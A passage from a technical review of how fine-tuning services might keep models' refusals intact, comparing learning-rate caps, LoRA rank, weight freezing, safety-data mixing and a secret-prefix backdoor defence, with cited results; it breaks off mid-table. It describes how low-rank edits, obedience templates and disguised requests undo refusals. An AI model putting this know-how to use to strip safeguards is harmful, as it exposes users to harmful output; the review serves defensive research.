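The safety benefit of a two-epoch limit is also doubtful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that accuracy was usually highest in the last of five epochs, when safety had often recovered, so stopping at two could leave customers with a model that is both less accurate and less safe. The limit also wouldn't prevent the damage that Guo and colleagues saw after training on just 100 harmless examples. Customers could also get around it by repeating each example in the uploaded file.

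A minimum batch size has a similar problem. With 500 examples and three epochs, a batch size of 16 gives about 94 steps, while 64 gives about 23. The 2023 grid suggests that larger batches are somewhat safer at a fixed learning rate. But Joshi and colleagues argue that small batches can be better at low learning rates, because the model needs enough small steps to learn the task. A provider that both lowered the maximum learning rate and raised the minimum batch size could leave customers with small datasets unable to train a useful model.

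Of the three settings, a cap on the learning rate has the best support, but the cap would have to depend on the training method. Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same harmless data at the officially recommended rates, 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA. A limit of 0.00002 on both would leave full fine-tuning unchanged but cut the usual LoRA rate to a fifth. For customers with demanding tasks, the provider could allow more epochs at the lower rate, which would take more computing time but recover at least some of the lost performance.

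## Does training fewer weights protect safety behavior?

A fine-tuning provider decides which of the model's weights a customer's training can change. Many services train a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model, and Google Cloud caps the adapter's size. A provider could also freeze the parts of the model that matter most for refusals, or train them more slowly. In experiments, these measures have sometimes reduced the damage to safety behavior, but adapters with less than 1% as many weights as the model have still undone refusals.

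### How much of the model an adapter can change

With its scaling factor included, a LoRA adapter of rank *r* turns a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W* into

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, which together have *r*(*d* + *k*) entries. At rank 16, that is 131,072 weights for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or roughly 0.8% of the number in the matrix itself. Trained weights are usually a smaller share of the whole model, because many adapters attach to only some of its matrices.

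In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) used rank-32 adapters with 16.8 million trainable weights, about 0.25% of a 7-billion-weight model. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with a rank-32 adapter raised its harmful response rate from 0% to 31.7%, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

Training a few weights can still change many. Even at rank 1, where *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, *BA* usually changes every entry of *W*, because each entry of *BA* is a number from *B* times a number from *A*. The change can also be large at any rank, since multiplying every number in *B* by ten makes *BA* ten times larger.

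An adapter's rank, *r*, limits the variety of changes it can make to a layer's output. For an input *x*, the adapter adds a multiple of *B*(*Ax*) to the output. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* turns those numbers into a change in the output. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to 16 features of the input and push the output in 16 directions. Refusals seem to depend on too few features in each layer for this limit to protect them, though it would if they depended on hundreds.

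### Why a small adapter can undo refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama 2 chat models for components that matter for safety but not for ordinary work. For each weight matrix, they found the output directions that were most active when the model refused harmful requests, and those that were most active when it answered ordinary ones. They then subtracted

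$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

from the matrix. Here Π*ˢ* keeps only the top safety directions, and *I* − Π*ᵘ* removes anything that overlaps with the top ordinary directions.

Removing six safety directions from each weight matrix, while protecting the top 96 ordinary ones, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate from 0 to 71% on 100 AdvBench requests. Responses counted as harmful if they contained no common refusal phrase. The model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed at 58%. The change to each matrix has a rank of at most six, so a rank-8 adapter could reproduce it exactly.

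The result proves that a low-rank change can remove refusals, but not that a customer's harmless data would lead training to it. Li, Si and colleagues offer a reason why training might move that way. They assume that harmless prompts partly activate the weights that respond most to harmful ones. Call that part of the matrix $W_S$, and let *X* be the layer's inputs from the customer's data. If the size of $W_S X$ is greater than γ, then

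$$\lVert W_S\, G^{\top} \rVert > \gamma\, \sigma_{\min}\!\left(\nabla_Y L\right)$$

*G* is the gradient for the adapter's change to the matrix. The last term is the smallest singular value of the loss gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, which measures that gradient's strength in its weakest direction. If the left side were zero, training wouldn't disturb the safety weights at all, but the left side can't be zero when the right side is positive.

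The bound doesn't contain the adapter's rank, so it gives no reason to expect a smaller adapter to avoid the problem. It can also be very weak, since the smallest singular value may be close to zero, and it doesn't show whether the disturbance weakens or strengthens refusals.

The same researchers looked for the disturbance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained simple classifiers on the original model's internal activity to recognize harmful requests paired with safe responses. When they applied these classifiers to the model after LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. Li, Si and colleagues conclude that the changed activity no longer triggers a refusal. But a classifier trained before fine-tuning can also fail because the model now represents the same information differently, and Guo and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model still had much of the information it needed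 to refuse.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA and compared the result with their two full fine-tuning runs, one with default settings and one with the best settings they found.

| Test | Full, default settings | Full, tuned settings | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests (AdvBench) | 15.96% | 4.62% | 3.72% |
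| Harmful answers to SafetyInstruct requests | 8.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 57.50% | 48.85% | 44.40% |
| Compliance with harmless prompts | 80.48% | 74.76% | 73.33% |
| Factual accuracy (TruthfulQA) | 32.58 | 37.22 | 42.78 |

LoRA produced about three-quarters fewer harmful answers to direct requests than full fine-tuning, but most of that advantage disappears when full fine-tuning uses tuned settings. Compared with that tuned run, LoRA gave about five fewer harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts and complied with slightly fewer harmless prompts. A provider that already uses gentle settings for full fine-tuning might gain little safety by switching to LoRA, though it would still save memory.

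Kim and colleagues explain the result by saying that LoRA limits the size of weight updates, but its formula limits only their rank. The adapter may have changed the weights less in this experiment, but they don't state its rank or learning rate, so readers can't check. They also leave out LoRA's MT-Bench score, so readers can't rule out that the LoRA model stayed safer partly because it learned less from Dolly.

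LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect, and *A* gets no gradient until *B* has moved. Li, Si and colleagues, for example, used a rate of 0.0002, ten times the recommended rate for full fine-tuning of Llama 2. If researchers switch to LoRA without raising the learning rate, the model may seem safer only because it is learning slowly.

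LoRA doesn't guarantee a low harmful response rate. Li, Si and colleagues measured a rate of 31.7% on the same Llama model that reached only 3.72% in Kim and colleagues' test. Both groups used AdvBench requests, but their training data and judges differed. Qi and colleagues measured 5.2% after full fine-tuning on Alpaca, though they counted refusal phrases instead of using Llama Guard. Their result suggests that full fine-tuning with well-chosen settings can do less damage than LoRA at a high learning rate.

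Experiments that add safety behavior show more clearly what LoRA preserves. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used either method to train ordinary chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | MT-Bench | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43% |
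| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.49% |

Full fine-tuning met the training goal slightly better than LoRA but damaged the models' other abilities much more. When Mou and colleagues read the answers, they found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests, which probably explains much of Llama's large drop in MMLU score.

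If LoRA behaves the same way on customer data, it should preserve more of the starting model's refusals but reduce task performance somewhat. However, the abilities that survived here were knowledge and instruction following. Peng and colleagues found these to be more robust than refusals, so LoRA could preserve them and still lose the refusals.

The results from image models are mixed. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 methods for stopping Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with public weights, from producing nudity, violence and other unsafe images. Each version of the model was then fine-tuned on ordinary captioned photographs. The safeguards survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning for six of the methods, equally well for one and worse for four. LoRA had the advantage of running for only one to three epochs, while full fine-tuning ran for 10 to 20. It still did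 worse for four methods, which suggests that the way developers build in safety matters as much as the number of weights a customer trains.

### Does a lower rank help?

Li, Si and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on rank in language models. They trained four models on Alpaca for one epoch with plain LoRA at ranks 16 and 32, then tested them on about 156 requests, the 30% of AdvBench they had set aside.

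| Model | Before training | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

Doubling the rank made one model more harmful and the other three less harmful. Some of these differences are only a few answers, and a different random seed could have produced them. The table does not support the idea that a lower rank reliably protects refusals.

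Two variants of LoRA complicate this. PiSSA starts the adapter from the largest components of the original matrix, and its harmful response rate was higher at rank 32 for all four models, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. DoRA, which handles the size and direction of the weights separately, had mixed results.

In a second experiment, the same researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 commonsense questions. Each cell gives average accuracy on eight commonsense tests, then the harmful response rate.

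| Rank | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2% / 7.8% | 61.3% / 2.9% | 61.2% / 5.8% |
| 32 | 60.5% / 5.8% | 61.9% / 7.8% | 61.9% / 9.4% |
| 64 | 62.8% / 8.5% | 63.5% / 9.4% | 65.9% / 10.1% |

Accuracy rose with rank for all three methods. The harmful response rate rose steadily for DoRA and PiSSA but showed no clear trend for plain LoRA. With plain LoRA, limiting the rank to 16 instead of 64 would have lowered accuracy by more than three points and the harmful response rate by 0.7 points, or about one answer. With DoRA, the same limit would have lowered accuracy by about two points and prevented about ten harmful answers. A provider that caps rank would need to check how the cap affects the kind of adapter it trains.

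Experiments that vary the rank also have to hold the scaling factor, α/r, constant. If α stays at 16, raising the rank from 8 to 32 cuts the factor from 2 to 0.5, so a larger adapter could look safer only because it changes the model less.

The most consistent evidence for a low rank comes from image models. Alam and colleagues tested ranks of 4, 8 and 16 on four safety methods and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the robustness score fell with each increase in rank in all 12 combinations. They define the score as

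$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$$

where Δ*h* is the change in harmfulness after fine-tuning, in percentage points. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a higher one means the model became safer.

This formula makes small changes look large. For a method called SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 0.742 at rank 4 to 0.571 at rank 8 and 0.398 at rank 16. Those scores correspond to changes in harmfulness of about −1.1, −0.3 and +0.4 points. In all 12 combinations, the model was more harmful at rank 16 than at rank 4, but only by about 1.2 to 2.3 points, which would be hard to detect in most of the language model experiments. Suppressing unsafe images may also work differently from refusing a request.

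The best rank for resisting deliberate attacks depends on the type of attack. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested ranks from 4 to 512 on data that an attacker had tampered with. Higher ranks were more robust to corrupted examples meant to lower general performance, but more vulnerable to backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. On clean data, performance was about the same at every rank, whereas it rose steadily with rank on the commonsense questions. How much a rank limit reduces performance therefore seems to depend on what customers are training the model to do.

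### What can a rank-1 safety adapter tell us?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used very small adapters to add safety behavior to three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. These models had learned to reason through hard problems but often answered harmful requests. The researchers trained the adapters on harmful requests paired with refusals.

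Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at math, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank-1 LoRA gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a math test, and close to the best on a science test. In most of that model's layers, the changes from full fine-tuning had a much higher effective rank, roughly 40 to 100.

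If a rank-1 change to each matrix can add refusals, a similarly small change can plausibly remove them, which fits Wei and colleagues' result with six directions. The reasoning experiments don't show that a rank-1 adapter trained on a customer's harmless data would leave refusals intact, because they added safety as the new skill and tested whether reasoning was preserved, while a fine-tuning service has to preserve safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against confusing the two situations.

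Their theory even suggests that the customer's case is harder. They studied a simplified model based on linear regression and found that, when the rank is higher than the new task needs, the damage to an existing ability is roughly

$$\text{damage} \propto \frac{r - r_{\text{task}}}{\text{dimension of the existing ability}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the rank the new task needs. Reasoning presumably depends on many dimensions, so it can tolerate some excess rank. Refusals seem to depend on only a few, so the same excess would damage them more.

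This argument would support giving each customer the lowest rank at which the model can learn the task. A provider can't easily determine that rank from an uploaded file, and if it chose one too low, the model wouldn't learn the task well. The theory also comes from a much simpler system than a language model, and the plain LoRA results above don't show the pattern it predicts.

Even the evidence on adding safety is inconsistent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that LoRA stopped being effective when they added safety to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which they attribute to the lower dimension of instruction following. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA had a large advantage on the same kind of model. The two groups used different data and tests, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

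### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

Instead of limiting the number of trained weights, a provider could try to protect the right ones. Wei and colleagues located them by estimating how much the loss on a refusal would change if a given weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

They averaged this score over a set of refusals, computed it again for ordinary answers, and looked for weights that scored high only for the refusals. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights, chosen this way, destroyed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

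Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the few weights that seem essential to safety would preserve refusals. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest on 10, 50 or 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They then measured harmful response rates on 100 AdvBench requests by counting refusal phrases.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
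|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with ten examples but hardly at all with 100. Even with two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model answered 89 of the 100 harmful requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new pathways around the frozen weights. A frozen weight still does the same calculation, but the weights around it can change its inputs or override its output.

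These runs were unusually damaging, which may have made freezing look less effective than it would be in an ordinary fine-tuning job. A hundred Alpaca examples raised the harmful response rate to 94%, while Qi and colleagues measured 5.2% after a full epoch with the same kind of test, so the training settings here were probably much harsher. At a low learning rate, new pathways might form more slowly, and freezing might protect the model for longer.

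Wei and colleagues don't report how well the partly frozen models learned from fine-tuning, so how much freezing would hurt customers' results is also unknown. The harm could be considerable, because many of the components that matter most for safety also matter for ordinary work. Removing just the top safety direction from each matrix, without first separating it from ordinary abilities, cut average accuracy from 58% to 38%. Freezing such components would stop customers from adapting parts of the model that their tasks may need.

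The method also doesn't fit LoRA services well, because an adapter changes the effective value of nearly every weight in the matrices it attaches to. A provider could attach no adapter to certain matrices or layers, but it couldn't protect scattered individual weights without changing how LoRA works. *SaLoRA* and *Safe LoRA* (2024) instead restrict the direction of the adapter's changes.

### Slower training for sensitive parts of the model

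In *Towards Secure Tuning*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave different learning rates to different modules, the separate weight matrices in each layer of a model. Each layer of the Llama models they studied has four modules in its attention part (query, key, value and output) and three in its feed-forward part (gate, up and down).

To find the modules that matter for safety, the researchers took 200 harmful requests and made each one harmless by changing as few words as possible, such as replacing "exploit vulnerabilities" with "enhance security measures". They then trained a small classifier on half of the pairs to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activity in the model's last layer, and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was at least 97.5% on all four models they analyzed.

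Du and colleagues then set half of a module's rows or columns to zero and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. Early layers were more sensitive than late ones, and query and key modules were more sensitive than the others. Some modules had little effect when damaged separately but a large effect when damaged together, so a provider can't test each module and add up the results. They therefore used a search that starts from the deepest layer and collects modules in the second half of the model until damaging them would affect the classifier.

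The modules in this robust set train at the normal learning rate, and all others train more slowly. In tests with general instructions, the normal rate was 0.0002 and the slower rate was 0.00000002, which is 10,000 times lower and effectively freezes the slower modules. Du and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on three Llama models for three epochs and tested them on two sets of direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, a much stricter standard than Qi and colleagues used.

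With Alpaca answers written by GPT-3, the average harmful response rate rose by 59.6 points after standard training but by only 14.3 after module-wise training. With answers written by GPT-4, the increases were 34.9 and 4.3 points. General quality scores were almost the same after both kinds of training. But both left the models less useful than before, so this test can't show whether customers would still get what they trained for.

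A second experiment is more informative because it taught the models something new. Du and colleagues invented symbols for mathematical operations and trained the models on 900 examples of their use, mixed with 3,000 general examples. The learning rates were 0.000005 and 0.0000002, a milder ratio of 25 to 1, and the team chose checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

| Model | Training | Epochs | Accuracy on the new task | Harmful response rate |
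|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0 | 15% | 9.1% |
| | Standard | 6 | 88% | 31.6% |
| | Module-wise | 8 | 87% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0 | 11% | 4.4% |
| | Standard | 6 | 89% | 15.4% |
| | Module-wise | 8 | 89% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0 | 89% | 3.4% |
| | Standard | 3 | 100% | 21.1% |
| | Module-wise | 6 | 100% | 9.7% |

Few experiments compare safety at such similar levels of task performance. Module-wise training prevented more than half of the rise in harmful responses for each model and lowered accuracy by at most one point. The main drawback was longer training. The Llama 2 models trained for two more epochs, and Llama 3.1 trained for three more, which doubled the length of its training run.

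The experiment doesn't establish that choosing the right modules caused the improvement. Lowering the learning rate for most of the model also reduces the total change in its weights, and Kim and colleagues found that a lower learning rate with extra epochs can preserve safety without targeting specific modules. A fairer test would include one model trained with the same reduced learning rate for all modules and another with the reduced rate applied to a random set of modules, both stopped at the same accuracy.

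Du and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of layers to train affects how much safety behavior is lost. When they trained only four layers at a time under the same conditions, training the first four generally damaged safety the most and training the last four damaged it the least. But the last layers might also have learned less from the data, so task performance needs to be measured too.

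### Would the layers have to be found again for each model?

Du and colleagues trained a separate classifier and ran a separate search for each starting model. A provider would have to repeat both steps for each new model, but not for each customer. The search needs only a few hundred short requests and no fine-tuning, so it should take little compute compared with the extra epochs in every later job.

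A provider couldn't safely rely on the general pattern instead of doing the search. The pattern held for both Llama 2 and Vicuna, but Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so the agreement is weak evidence about other families. Researchers who used different methods also singled out different layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that changing 16 middle layers worked better for adding refusals than changing early or late ones. Guo and colleagues found that the final layer had the most influence on whether a fine-tuned model refused, while Du and colleagues consider the late layers the safest to train.

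These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers tested the layers in different ways. Zeroing part of an early layer disrupts every layer after it, so an early layer can look important for safety when the model needs it to understand the request at all. A middle layer may be the best place to recognize harm, and the choice between refusing and answering may become visible in the last layer.

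The studies also disagree about which kind of module matters most. Du and colleagues found the attention query and key modules most sensitive. Wei and colleagues found that safety and ordinary abilities overlapped less in the feed-forward modules, so freezing those would reduce task performance less. For adding refusals, Xue and Mirzasoleiman got better results from training only the feed-forward "up" modules than from training all the feed-forward modules. A provider would therefore have to confirm any choice of modules by fine-tuning its own model on harmless data and measuring both refusals and task performance.

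## Does mixing safety examples into the customer's data work?

In safety data mixing, the provider adds harmful requests paired with safe answers to the customer's training file and leaves the training settings unchanged. In experiments, a few hundred such examples have prevented much of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's refusals. The protection is weaker when a harmful request resembles the customer's task more than it resembles the added examples. Adding too many refusals can also make the model refuse harmless questions.

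### What the provider adds

A safety example has the same form as any other training example. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built a set, reused in several later studies, from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe reply, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and the reply was that the model couldn't give advice on breaking the law.

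If safety examples make up a share *p* of the combined data, training reduces

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{customer}} + p\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

The second term, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, penalizes a model for losing its refusals.

The simplest method is to shuffle the safety examples into the customer's data, which leaves to chance when the model sees them. At a 5% share and a batch size of 16, about 44% of training steps contain no safety example. At a 1% share and the same batch size, there is a one-in-five chance that none appears in the first ten steps, when Qi and colleagues saw most of the damage to Llama 2. A provider could instead include one safety example in every batch of 16, a share of about 6%. A 2024 method called Lisa alternates between stretches of training on safety data and stretches on customer data.

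### How many examples are enough?

Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. They scored its answers with a model trained on human ratings of harm. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the data, about the same share as in AWS's example mix for Nova Forge. Reducing harmfulness substantially took 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 2% to 5%. Even with 2,000, scores on three standard benchmarks fell by less than half a point.

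Over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples. With 2,000 safety examples (about 9% of the data), the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

These thresholds may not apply to a fine-tuning API. Bianchi and colleagues started from a LLaMA model with no safety training, so their examples had to teach refusals, whereas a provider's examples only have to preserve them. A safety-trained model may need fewer examples, and over-refusal may begin at a different point. In their survey experiments, Li and colleagues found that the effect of a defense depends on the model's architecture and its existing safety training.

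Kim and colleagues tested mixing on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model. They used rehearsal, a continual learning technique that draws old examples at random from a fixed store and adds them to the new training data. Their store held the safety data from Bianchi and colleagues. They measured harmful response rates on AdvBench by counting refusal phrases.

| Training | Dolly: harmful response rate | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful response rate | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
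|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| With safety examples | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| Tuned settings, no safety examples | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |

Adding safety examples cut harmful answers by about 70% after training on Dolly and by nearly half after training on Alpaca. The changes in MT-Bench score are too small to interpret because Kim and colleagues' reported scores are inconsistent. Tuning the learning rate and batch size worked about as well as adding safety examples. Combining the two might work better, but Kim and colleagues don't report a run that does so. They also don't state what share of the training data was safety examples, so a provider can't reproduce the mix.

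Mixing in a 5% share of safety examples lengthens a job by only about 5%, whereas a 50% share doubles it. However, a fixed percentage fails on very small files, because 5% of a ten-example job is half an example. A provider would also need to set a minimum number of safety examples.

### Harmful requests that resemble the customer's task

The added examples may protect a model only against requests similar to them. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions.

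In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a larger mismatch. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for six epochs on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and added 2,483 safety examples for one epoch, so safety examples were about 5% of what the model saw. They tested the model on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Adding the safety examples cut the harmful response rate from 11.00% to 0.25%.

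A second test contained 100 requests that begin like math problems and end with a harmful task. One starts with the price of beer for a party and ends by asking for a post that urges friends to compete at drunk driving. The original model answered 4 of the requests harmfully. It answered 22 harmfully after training on GSM8K alone, and still answered 14 harmfully when safety examples were mixed into the training data. A provider that tested only direct requests would have concluded that mixing had solved the problem.

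Rewriting the safety examples to match the customer's data could close this gap. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave another language model a sample of the customer's data and had it rewrite each safety example in the same format and style. For instance, if a customer's file consists of multiple-choice questions, a rewritten example might present a harmful request as a multiple-choice question and still end in a refusal.

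They tested this on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, with a 10% share of safety data. The training data came from PIQA, a collection of questions about everyday physical tasks. In some runs they disguised an attack by wrapping the questions in a template with an instruction to be absolutely obedient, rewriting them as varied instructions, or doing both. The figures are harmful response rates on AdvBench requests, measured with a classifier from the HarmBench test suite.

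| Form of the PIQA data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Format-matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Obedience template | 55.96% | 23.85% | 0.00% |
| Rewritten as instructions | 29.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Both changes | 28.27% | 12.12% | 0.00% |

Format matching also needed far fewer examples. In the same kind of test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 1% share of matched examples usually brought the harmful response rate below 5%. When the data had both changes, ordinary safety examples didn't bring the rate below 40%, even at a 50% share.

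The effect of safety examples on task accuracy depended on the form of the customer's data. In the usual format, accuracy changed little, from 86.89% without safety examples to 89.07% with matched ones, and it also changed little with the obedience template. On the data rewritten as instructions, accuracy fell from 76.12% to 68.85% with matched examples and to 20.89% with ordinary ones, which is so low that the model may have stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. On the data with both changes, accuracy rose from 61.75% to 80.33% with matched examples and to 81.97% with ordinary ones.

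These results are only indirect evidence about ordinary customers, because the large improvements all came on data that the researchers had altered to attack the model. When they left the data in its usual format, there were no harmful answers for safety examples to reduce. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none to AdvBench requests after training on any of seven task datasets, including GSM8K. Eiras and colleagues conclude that customers who train on such tasks are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident.

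Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion depends on the test. After their GSM8K training, the model's harmful response rate was only 0.26% on AdvBench but 11.00% on DirectHarm4. They also trained for six epochs instead of one, which may account for some of the difference. Harmless task data can evidently do damage that AdvBench doesn't detect. Nobody in these studies tested format-matched examples against the requests disguised as math problems, where they should help most.

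Format matching also requires the provider to rewrite safety examples for each customer's job. At a 1% share, PIQA's 16,113 examples would need about 160 short rewritten texts, which is little work for a language model. A more serious concern, which Eiras and colleagues warn about, is that a hostile customer could design examples in its file that make the rewriting model produce harmful answers in place of the safe ones.

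### Leaving out the safety prompt during training

The prompt around each request can matter as much as the added examples. Providers and customers often start a conversation with a safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. Lyu and colleagues found that including the same prompt in the training data made the loss of safety worse, even though it makes training more like actual use. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, using no safety examples, and averaged the results over three seeds.

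| Prompt in training | Prompt at use | Math accuracy | Harmful response rate (DirectHarm4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| No training | Safety | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Safety | Safety | 33.51% | 18.08% |
| Safety | Plain | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| Plain | Safety | 30.00% | 1.08% |

The safest combination after training was to leave the safety prompt out of the training data and add it when using the model. This lowered accuracy by about three points compared with using the plain prompt throughout. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change cut the harmful response rate from 22.75% to 4.50% and lowered math accuracy by 0.3 points.

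This may be because the model associates its new habits with the prompt used in training. If it learns to answer everything under a safety prompt, that prompt would stop working, but a safety prompt absent from training would still work. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well.

This method also helped with the harmful requests disguised as math problems. When trained with the plain prompt and used with the safety prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 5 of the 100 requests without safety examples in the training data and 4 with them. Changing the prompt therefore reduced harmful answers more than adding 2,483 safety examples had.

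A provider runs the model, so it can add a safety prompt to every request, but it doesn't control the prompts in the customer's training file. If those already include safety instructions, adding different ones to requests may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues trained with one safety prompt and tested with another, safety still dropped noticeably. The provider would have to remove the customer's safety instructions from the training data, and customers who wrote them for good reasons might object. The added prompt could also conflict with the customer's own.

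### A secret prefix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, combined mixing with a change of prompt. Their method, often called BackdoorAlign, borrows the idea of a hidden trigger from backdoor attacks but uses it to produce safe behavior.

The provider generates a string of 150 random tokens and places it at the start of the system prompt in each safety example, but not in the customer's examples. During training, the model learns to connect the string with refusing harmful requests. The provider then adds the string to every request that users send, without showing it to them.

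Wang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful training examples with one safety example for each of 11 categories of harm. After training, they counted how many answers to 275 harmful requests contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Before training | No safety examples | Plain mixing | With secret prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

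The prefix has to be present both in training and at inference. Llama trained with the prefix but run without it had a harmful response rate of 26.18%. Adding the prefix at inference to a model trained with plain mixing gave a rate of 33.09%, almost the same as without it.

Wang and colleagues also tested harmless data, which is closer to an ordinary customer's job. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 conversation summaries or 1,000 database queries, with and without 55 prefixed safety examples. Task scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

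| Task | Harmful response rate, task data only | With prefixed safety examples | Task score, task data only | With prefixed safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6.55% | 0.73% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Database queries | 8.73% | 0.73% | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The method reduced the rate of harmful answers from about 20% to 2% in both cases and slightly lowered task performance. But the 55 safety examples made up about 5% of the data, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the same share without the prefix on harmless data, so the prefix may have contributed little. They also took the safety examples and the test requests from the same collection, which makes any kind of mixing look more effective. The final rates are lower than the original model's 3.27%, so the models may have become more cautious, but the tests didn't check whether they refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

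The prefix may not need to be secret if the customer is honest. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly so that a hostile customer couldn't guess the prefix and train against it. When they used Meta's ordinary safety prompt as the prefix in the 100-example attack, the harmful response rate was 7.64%. That was about 11 harmful answers more than with random tokens, but far fewer than with plain mixing. A provider could therefore add a readable safety prompt to its own examples and leave it off the customer's, which is close to what Lyu and colleagues recommend.

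Either kind of prefix makes every later request longer. For a customer who makes a million requests a month, a 150-token prefix would add 150 million input tokens. The method also can't protect a model once the customer has its weights, because the customer can leave the prefix out.

### A single example after training

Some recent work suggests that a provider could use far fewer safety examples by training on them after the customer's job. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on customer data, then trained them for ten more epochs on a single safety example. The example pairs a question about how to bypass a system's security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The researchers measured harmful response rates with the HarmBench classifier.

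| Model and task | Before training | After customer training | After one safety example |
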